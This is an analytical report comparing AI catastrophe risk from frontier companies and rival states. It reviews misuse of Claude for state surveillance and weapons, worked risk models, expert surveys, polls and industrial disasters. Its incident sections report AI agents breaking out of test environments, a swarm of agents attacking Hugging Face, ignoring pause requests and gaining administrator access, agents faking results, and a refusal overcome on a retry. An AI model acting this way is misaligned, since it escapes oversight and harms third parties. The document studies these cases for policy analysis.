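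| China | Files on dissidents, religious leaders and Uyghurs abroad | Police and state security in some cases, probably contractors in others |
| Iran | Tools to identify and monitor Iranians | Paramilitary and domestic security bodies |
| Mali | A system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | A consultant working with state intelligence |
| United Arab Emirates | A covert campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Government officials |

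The surveillance cases support the argument that AI can replace the people a regime needs for repression. Anthropic says that a Chinese intelligence unit monitoring religious groups once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Mali, one consultant used Claude in place of a team of engineers, which shows that the danger isn't limited to China.

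So far, AI seems to have made old forms of repression cheaper. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, said AI wasn't changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Lower costs can still matter a great deal, because a government that could once afford to watch only a thousand people may now be able to watch a million.

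Claude's safeguards worked unevenly. In one Chinese case, Claude refused to prepare a report on possible unrest, but after another attempt it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". In Mali, banning the consultant stopped further design work but not the finished system, which uses other models and runs on the government's own computers.

The Next Web also reports six cases of people using Claude to write software for conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic describes five further cases of biological research that could support weapons development, including one project intended for a military institute. It withheld the countries' names and doesn't claim the scientists meant harm. It thinks Claude gave only limited help in the most worrying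 case, a study of bird flu, because the researcher had access only to weaker models.

The United States also uses AI for surveillance and military work, and its armed forces have used Claude. Hyams, who fears that AI is providing tools for authoritarianism, links to reports that the Pentagon plans to make Palantir's software a core military system and that the immigration service uses the company's AI to track immigrants. These uses may be lawful, and courts and journalists can challenge them more easily than in China. But lawful uses can also concentrate power, and lists of incidents rarely include them.

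### Why a count misleads

None of the escapes described here involved a Chinese laboratory's model. Chinese laboratories may be more careful, but they may also have less capable agents, run fewer tests or leave their failures unreported.

A laboratory may have a clean record simply because it has run fewer tests. Anthropic's six bad runs amount to about one in 23,500. A Chinese laboratory that was equally careless but had run only 10,000 such tests would have about a 65 per cent chance of having had no break-in, if each run carried the same independent risk. Four of Anthropic's six bad runs came from the same badly designed test, and if failures cluster in this way, a clean record is even more likely.

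Less capable agents also cause fewer accidents. An agent that can't escape a poorly isolated test environment does no harm outside it, so a laboratory with weak models can have poor security for years without an incident. American companies run the strongest models, so they encounter these failures first.

A failure enters the record only if somebody finds it and makes it public, which can take months:

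| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Detected in September 2025 | November 2025 | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Anthropic's break-ins | From April 2026 | July 2026 | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Google's break-ins | May 2026 | September 2026 | A newspaper's questions |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 | Hugging Face's announcement, then an alert at OpenAI |

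Anthropic might not have found its break-ins if OpenAI had stayed silent. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. A company that never searches its records can therefore look safer than one that searches and publishes what it finds. If the public punishes only the company that publishes, fewer companies will search.

States conceal far more than companies do. Most of the state cases described here came to light because Anthropic, an American company, could see what its own users were doing. It can't observe a Chinese agency that runs a Chinese model on its own computers. Anthropic also chose its published cases because they were notable or new, so they aren't a representative sample even of Claude's misuse. The selection also favors the American government, because an American agency that uses Claude under a contract isn't breaking Anthropic's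 rules, while a user in Iran breaks them just by getting access.

Even the number of incidents depends on what one counts. The OECD's AI incident monitor covers all of Anthropic's break-ins in a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), while Anthropic counts three incidents and six test runs. GTG-1002 can be counted as one campaign or as about thirty attempted break-ins. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehavior by major developers' agents, but these include both agents that faked their results and agents that broke out of tests.

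Counting incidents also gives the same weight to very different harms. The attack on Hugging Face and the surveillance system in Mali would each count as one, although the system in Mali probably threatens more people today and the attack is better evidence about loss of control.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. They show that agents can escape and that governments use AI for repression, but not how often such events would grow into something much worse. Estimating that requires other methods, such as studying past disasters in other industries.

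### Amodei's extrapolation

Amodei thinks the small amount of damage at Hugging Face should not reassure anyone, because an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. The internet takeover he fears in 2027 would use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. He expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

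OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot". The part of Amodei's argument about misalignment has good support, because hundreds of agents joined an attack that they recognized as outside their task, and the company running them didn't notice for a week. The timing and amount of damage he describes are much less certain, and he presents them as a worry rather than a calculated estimate.

One reason for doubt is that the agents were running without the protections OpenAI gives its products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says those protections would have detected the attack. This is the company's own judgment after the event, and it gives little reassurance about internal tests, where companies run their newest models with fewer safeguards. But it suggests that a known and practical measure could have caught this swarm early.

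The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers. Activity against Hugging Face fell on July 12, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, and OpenAI began stopping the remaining tests on July 19. To maintain a lasting botnet, agents would have to copy themselves to computers outside OpenAI or leave behind programs that kept working without them. But by July 19 the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so a more capable swarm might be harder to switch off.

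Amodei describes the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to help others. But many of these agents had little budget left, and some believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they were giving up very little. OpenAI found that agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Taking over the internet would probably require much better coordination than breaking into one company.

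His argument also assumes that agents will remain just as misaligned when they become more capable. Anthropic's most recent model was the only one of the three that stopped when it recognized a real target. That would be encouraging if it were part of a trend, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three unrelated incidents.

These doubts are strongest for models that a company runs on its own computers, where it can add monitoring and stop the agents. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A similar swarm built on open-weight models could run where no frontier developer can monitor it or switch it off.

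## Methods for comparing company and state risk

Since no AI catastrophe has happened yet, people comparing companies with rival states have to estimate the risk from each indirectly, for example by breaking a catastrophe into steps, asking experts or studying disasters in other industries. None of these methods gives a number that a government could rely on. They are more useful for finding out what someone has to believe to rank one source above the other.

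### A chain of probabilities

Nuclear engineers needed a way to estimate the risk of accidents that had never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. One of its tools, the event tree, starts with a failure such as a loss of cooling water and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that outcome. In an invented example, a reactor loses its cooling water once in 1,000 years and the emergency pumps then fail one time in 100, so the core melts about once in 100,000 years. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies the same principle to AI, since people find it easier to estimate single steps than a whole scenario.

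Comparing the risk from companies with the risk from a rival state requires at least two estimates for each source. These are the chance that it builds the first AI system capable of causing a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe if it does. Multiplying them gives the risk from that source. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies have an 85 per cent chance of being first and that their system would then have a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Their risk is 0.85 × 0.04, or 3.4 per cent. If a Chinese rival has the remaining 15 per cent chance of being first, and its system would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, its risk is 0.15 × 0.10, or 1.5 per cent.

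In this example the companies account for more than twice as much risk as the rival, although the rival's system is two and a half times as dangerous. The rival would be the larger source only if its system were more than about 5.7 times as dangerous as an American one. This threshold equals the odds of the Americans being first (0.85 divided by 0.15). It would fall to about 2.3 if their chance of being first were 70 per cent, and at 50 per cent the rival would be the larger source if its system were more dangerous by any amount.

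This break-even point doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is overall. The ratio is 5.7 whether someone thinks an American system would have a 0.1 per cent or a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. So two people can agree on which source of risk is larger while disagreeing about how worried to be.

The figures are much harder to agree on. American companies lead by some months in models and by much more in chips, which makes them more likely to be first, but there is no formula for converting a lead in months into a probability. Published estimates of the danger rarely depend on who builds the system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites several. Amodei has given a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has given 20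 per cent. In a 2023 survey question that did not specify the builder's country, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task.

The chain also assumes that only the first dangerous system matters. Suppose instead that whoever comes second also builds one, unless the first system has already caused a catastrophe, and that each side's system is as dangerous as before. The companies' risk rises only slightly, to 3.9 per cent, but the rival's rises to 9.7 per cent because the rival now builds a system in nearly every case. This reverses the ranking even though the estimates of each side's carelessness are unchanged.

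Both camps tend to hold views about decisive strategic advantage that weaken their own case. Those who fear China often argue that the first superintelligence would give its owner such an advantage. If so, the risk depends on who builds the first system, and the companies most likely to build it deserve most of the attention. Those who fear the companies often doubt that a lead would be decisive, but then a careless rival stays dangerous even if it comes second. The rival's 10 per cent would probably be lower in that case, since part of it reflects the danger that Beijing would use a decisive lead to dominate everyone else.

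Jackson and colleagues doubt that the engineers' method suits AI without major changes. The method works when people can list in advance the ways a system might fail, but AI systems are used in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their errors. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI calls for "state of the art" risk modeling but doesn't define it, and experts haven't agreed on what it is.

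One alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of one event depends on others and changes as evidence arrives. It could, for example, make the estimated danger from a rival depend on whether the rival is behind, and raise that estimate when a Chinese model fails a safety test. But it needs many more numbers, which experts find difficult to estimate accurately.

### What a slowdown would change

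The chain describes the risk as things stand. A government considering a slowdown needs to know the marginal risk, which includes the rival's response. Suppose that a slowdown gives American companies time to halve the danger of their system from 4 to 2 per cent, but cuts their chance of being first from 85 to 70 per cent:

| Source | Before the slowdown | After the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | 0.85 × 0.04 = 0.034 | 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014 |
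| Chinese rival | 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| Total | 0.049 | 0.044 |

The slowdown lowers the total risk from 4.9 to 4.4 per cent, even though the rival's risk doubles and is now the larger source. A government that looked only at the ranking might conclude that the slowdown was a mistake.

The slowdown stops helping if the companies' chance of being first falls below about 64 per cent, where the total is 4.9 per cent again. Each of the numbers stands for a premise that people dispute:

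| Number | Disputed premise | A reason to change it |
|---|---|---|
| The companies' chance of being first falls from 85 to 70 per cent | The rival carries on and catches up | A smaller fall, if Chinese laboratories depend on following American ones |
| The danger of their system falls from 4 to 2 per cent | Companies would use the time for safety, and the work would succeed | A smaller fall, if they spend the time on products |
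| The rival's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe | Chinese laboratories are less careful, or Beijing would abuse a lead | A lower figure, if they become more careful as they catch up |
| That 10 per cent stays the same | The rival doesn't react to the slowdown | A higher figure, if it takes more risks because it sees a chance to win |

Small changes in these numbers can reverse the result. If the companies reduced the danger of their system only to 3 per cent, the total would rise to 5.1 per cent and the slowdown would do harm. The slowdown would also do slight harm if the rival saw a chance to win and became more reckless, raising its danger from 10 to 12 per cent. If the rival relaxed instead and its danger fell to 8 per cent, the total would drop to 3.8 per cent.

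The calculation also helps explain why some officials reject even a modest slowdown. Taken literally, Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled away implies that a Chinese victory would certainly be catastrophic. On that assumption, halving the danger of the American system justifies giving up less than two percentage points of the chance of being first. Someone who believed this could still accept safety tests that delay a model by a few days, but almost nothing longer.

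An agreement would reduce the total risk far more than a slowdown by one side. If both sides slowed down and each halved the danger of its own system, American companies would keep their 85 per cent chance of being first and the total risk would fall by half, to about 2.5 per cent. This assumes that both sides keep the agreement, and the chance of that is the hardest part to estimate. The method works best for a single decision with a simple response, and poorly for a long contest in which each side keeps reacting to the other.

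### Dividing a risk between two causes

Commercial pressure and state rivalry can affect the same decision. A manager might shorten a safety test partly because a competitor is about to release a product and partly because officials want to stay ahead of China. The probability chain can't separate these pressures, because it assigns the whole catastrophe to whoever built the system.

Epidemiologists face this problem when two causes of a disease increase each other's effect. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a worker who smoked, breathed in asbestos and developed lung cancer. In the paper's data, the risk of lung cancer is 0.12 per cent with neither exposure, 0.95 per cent with smoking alone, 0.67 per cent with asbestos alone and 4.51 per cent with both.

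Without smoking, the worker's risk would have been 0.67 per cent instead of 4.51 per cent, so smoking seems to account for 85 per cent of that risk. By the same reasoning, asbestos accounts for 79 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many of the cancers needed both causes, and each calculation counts those cancers in full.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the risk of a catastrophe is 1 per cent with neither pressure, 3 per cent with commercial pressure alone, 2 per cent with state rivalry alone and 8 per cent with both. Starting from 8 per cent, removing commercial pressure would lower the risk by 6 percentage points, and removing state rivalry would lower it by 5. Removing both would lower it by 7 points, not the sum of 11, because 4 points arise only when the two pressures combine and are therefore counted in both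 reductions.

The Shapley value is a way of dividing the 7 points without counting any of them twice. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that it began in economics, as a fair way for producers to share a profit they had earned together. To calculate it, one adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each of them adds:

| Order | Commercial pressure adds | State rivalry adds |
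|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure, then state rivalry | 2 points (from 1 to 3) | 5 points (from 3 to 8) |
| State rivalry, then commercial pressure | 6 points (from 2 to 8) | 1 point (from 1 to 2) |
| Average | 4 points | 3 points |

Each pressure gets the points it causes alone plus half of the four shared points. Luo and colleagues' formula gives the same answer for this example. It attributes about 52 per cent of the worker's cancer to smoking, 46 per cent to asbestos and the rest to neither.

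According to *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), four properties make this division unique and fair. The shares add up to the total, causes that contribute equally get equal shares, and a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing. If there are two separate risks, a cause's shares of each add up to its share of the combined risk.

Shapley shares divide past or present risk fairly, which makes them more suitable for splitting a bill than for choosing what to do next. They could help decide, for example, how much of a safety fund should come from the industry and how much from the defense budget. A government that can remove only one pressure should instead compare the 6 points with the 5. If a treaty had already ended the rivalry between states, removing commercial pressure would reduce the risk by only 2 points.

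Courts sometimes hold one source of risk fully responsible for a harm, even if it contributed only a small part of the risk. Luo and colleagues describe a 2011 British case in which a person developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after being exposed to asbestos both at work and in the general environment. The workplace exposure had raised the risk by only about 18 per cent, but the Supreme Court held it fully responsible.

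The division also depends on how many causes one counts. Suppose a risk of 6 points exists only if the industry and the government both race. Each gets 3 points. If the industry is instead counted as two companies, and the risk exists only if both of them and the government race, each of the three gets 2 points. The industry's share rises from 3 points to 4, although the world is the same. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) cautions that these values measure players' relative responsibility within one game and are not meant for comparing different models.

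Luo and colleagues assume that neither cause produces the other and that neither ever protects anyone. These assumptions are reasonable for smoking and asbestos but doubtful for AI. Companies use competition with China to win political support, and governments encourage companies to race, so ending either kind of competition would probably weaken the other. Competition can also improve safety, as when OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators access.

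The biggest problem is a lack of data. Epidemiologists could observe people with neither exposure, one, or both. Frontier developers in 2026 work under both pressures, so nobody can observe what the risk would be under only one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen take a less ambitious approach and diagram how AI's effects on power and information feed into known dangers such as nuclear war. Such a diagram can show that two pressures reinforce each other, but not by how much.

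### Asking experts and voters

If nobody can measure the risk, researchers can still ask experts to judge it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

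The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

"Competitive dynamics" was among the most severe risks, with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.0 to 21.6. With practical and cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 7 per cent. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by a similar number of points, but only to 12 per cent. The experts may therefore think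 that racing is relatively easy to curb, though Saeri and colleagues warn that their study design can't establish why the estimates fell.

The study can't be used to rank companies against states, because it defines competitive dynamics as a race between "AI developers or state-like actors". Experts worried about OpenAI and Anthropic would have put their numbers under the same heading as experts worried about Washington and Beijing. Some of their comments separate the two. One participant thought the industry could easily make its own race less intense, for instance by forming a mutual insurer, but was less certain about the international level. Another wrote that commercial competition might worsen tensions between countries, or the other way round.

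The experts also rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk. They gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. One participant objected that calling regulators responsible for AI risks was like calling judges responsible for crimes. The study's definition of responsibility combined the duty to act, the ability to act and the contribution to the harm, so the ratings don't show which groups are most dangerous.

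The percentages are high partly because the threshold for a catastrophe includes a loss of $100 billion, which is far from the ruin of a society. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. People who study AI risk may also be more worried about it than other experts, and some of the panel had nominated themselves. Of those who gave their region, 79 per cent came from North America or Europe and 8 per cent from Asia, so the results are a poor guide to how people in China see the danger. The last round also ended before the break-ins of 2026.

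*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers about companies and governments separately. Researchers rated how much they trusted each actor to shape AI in the public interest, on a four-point scale from 0 to 3. Technology companies averaged 0.98, the US government 0.94, and the Chinese government only 0.38. Researchers who worked only in the United States gave the Chinese military 0.30. Trust was low for all four. The survey predates ChatGPT, and it measured trust rather than the chance of a catastrophe, so a respondent could deeply distrust a government and still think it unlikely to build the most dangerous system.

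Polls of the American public address the comparison more directly, but their results depend on the wording of the question. America's New Majority Project found that a plurality considered Chinese leadership in AI a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. The project has a political purpose, since it advises readers that the threat from China can "soften support for restrictions" on AI. Even so, it found that only a minority wanted rapid development.

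Other polls asked what the country should do. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if those rules might let China take the lead. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025 eight in ten voters favored a careful approach, and two in ten wanted to move quickly to stay ahead of countries like China. An AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half thought the same about competing with China.

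These results are compatible, because a voter can fear a Chinese lead more than fast development at home and still want stricter rules. The larger danger isn't always the one a government can do most about. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* instead compares technology companies with the voters' own government. Voters named the companies as the greater threat by 52 to 47 per cent, whereas in 2019 they had named the government by 58 to 35.

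None of these surveys asks for the numbers in the probability chain. A better survey would ask experts, including experts in China, how likely each country's developers are to build the first dangerous system, and how likely a catastrophe would be if they did. The answers would still be opinions, but they would show whether experts disagree about who will be first or about who is more careless.

### Past disasters

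Companies and states have both caused disasters with older technologies, and historians know a good deal about what went wrong. Four of the best-known cases are:

| Disaster | Cause | Concealment | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, India, 1984. Gas from a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary killed thousands | Water entered a tank of toxic liquid while several safety systems were out of use | The company blamed sabotage | A $470 million settlement, and new safety laws in India and the United States |
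| Deepwater Horizon, Gulf of Mexico, 2010. An explosion at a BP well killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill | A blowout, after decisions that saved time and money | BP understated how much oil was escaping | A criminal conviction, costs of more than $60 billion and stricter drilling rules |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986. A reactor explosion killed about 30 people within months, and many more were expected to die of cancer | A badly run test on a reactor with a design flaw | The government kept silent for two days, then mainly blamed the operators | Changes to other reactors of the same type |
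| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979. Anthrax from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people | An accidental release from a secret weapons program | The government blamed tainted meat for 13 years | Little, since the illegal program continued |

Companies owned the Bhopal plant and the Soviet state owned Chernobyl, but at both, people were running equipment that was less safe than it should have been. At Bhopal, commercial pressure encouraged the companies to save money, and managers had shut down the refrigeration unit meant to keep the chemical cool. The Soviet state had no shareholders to please, but secrecy kept Chernobyl's operators from learning about a flaw that some Soviet specialists knew about.

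A state can conceal an accident for longer than a company can. BP's low estimates of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill lasted only weeks, because government scientists and outside experts could study video of the leak. The company later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress. After anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the secret police took away hospital records, and no Soviet court or newspaper could demand them back. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was to blame. Two years later, a team led by Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

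How far an actor was held to account depended on who had power over it. The United States could make BP pay because BP needed to keep doing business there. The victims of Bhopal had a much weaker position against an American parent company, and the $470 million settlement had to cover thousands of deaths and several hundred thousand injuries. A company can face a light penalty when the people it harms live in another country, and a foreign government would be in a similarly weak position against an American AI company.

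Both of the state disasters happened in the Soviet Union, so the table can't separate the effect of state control from that of dictatorship. The 1957 fire at Windscale, in a British reactor that made plutonium for nuclear weapons, helps separate the two. The government told the public about the fire and banned the sale of local milk, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report on its causes, partly because he feared that publishing it would damage nuclear cooperation with the United States. Democracies may also hide failures when they are competing to develop weapons, though they find it harder to hide the whole event.

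Accidents account for only a small part of the harm that states and companies have done. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward resulted from government policy and killed tens of millions of people. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about cancer while their products killed millions. A comparison limited to accidents leaves out the deliberate abuse of power, which is much of what people fear from a Chinese lead in AI and from an executive with sole control of a superintelligence.

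The lesson about concealment applies to AI better than the other lessons do, but AI failures may be even easier to hide than nuclear accidents. The world learned about Chernobyl because a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from it. If a Chinese or American laboratory lost control of a system inside its own network, other countries would have no such physical signal to detect.

Damage from AI could also spread further than damage from earlier disasters. The gas at Bhopal dispersed, and engineers eventually capped BP's well, but an AI system that copies itself to other computers could become harder to stop with time. After each of those earlier disasters, most of the world was unharmed and could write new rules before the next one. Companies and states may differ greatly in how well they learn from accidents, but that difference would not matter after a catastrophe from which nobody could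 recover.
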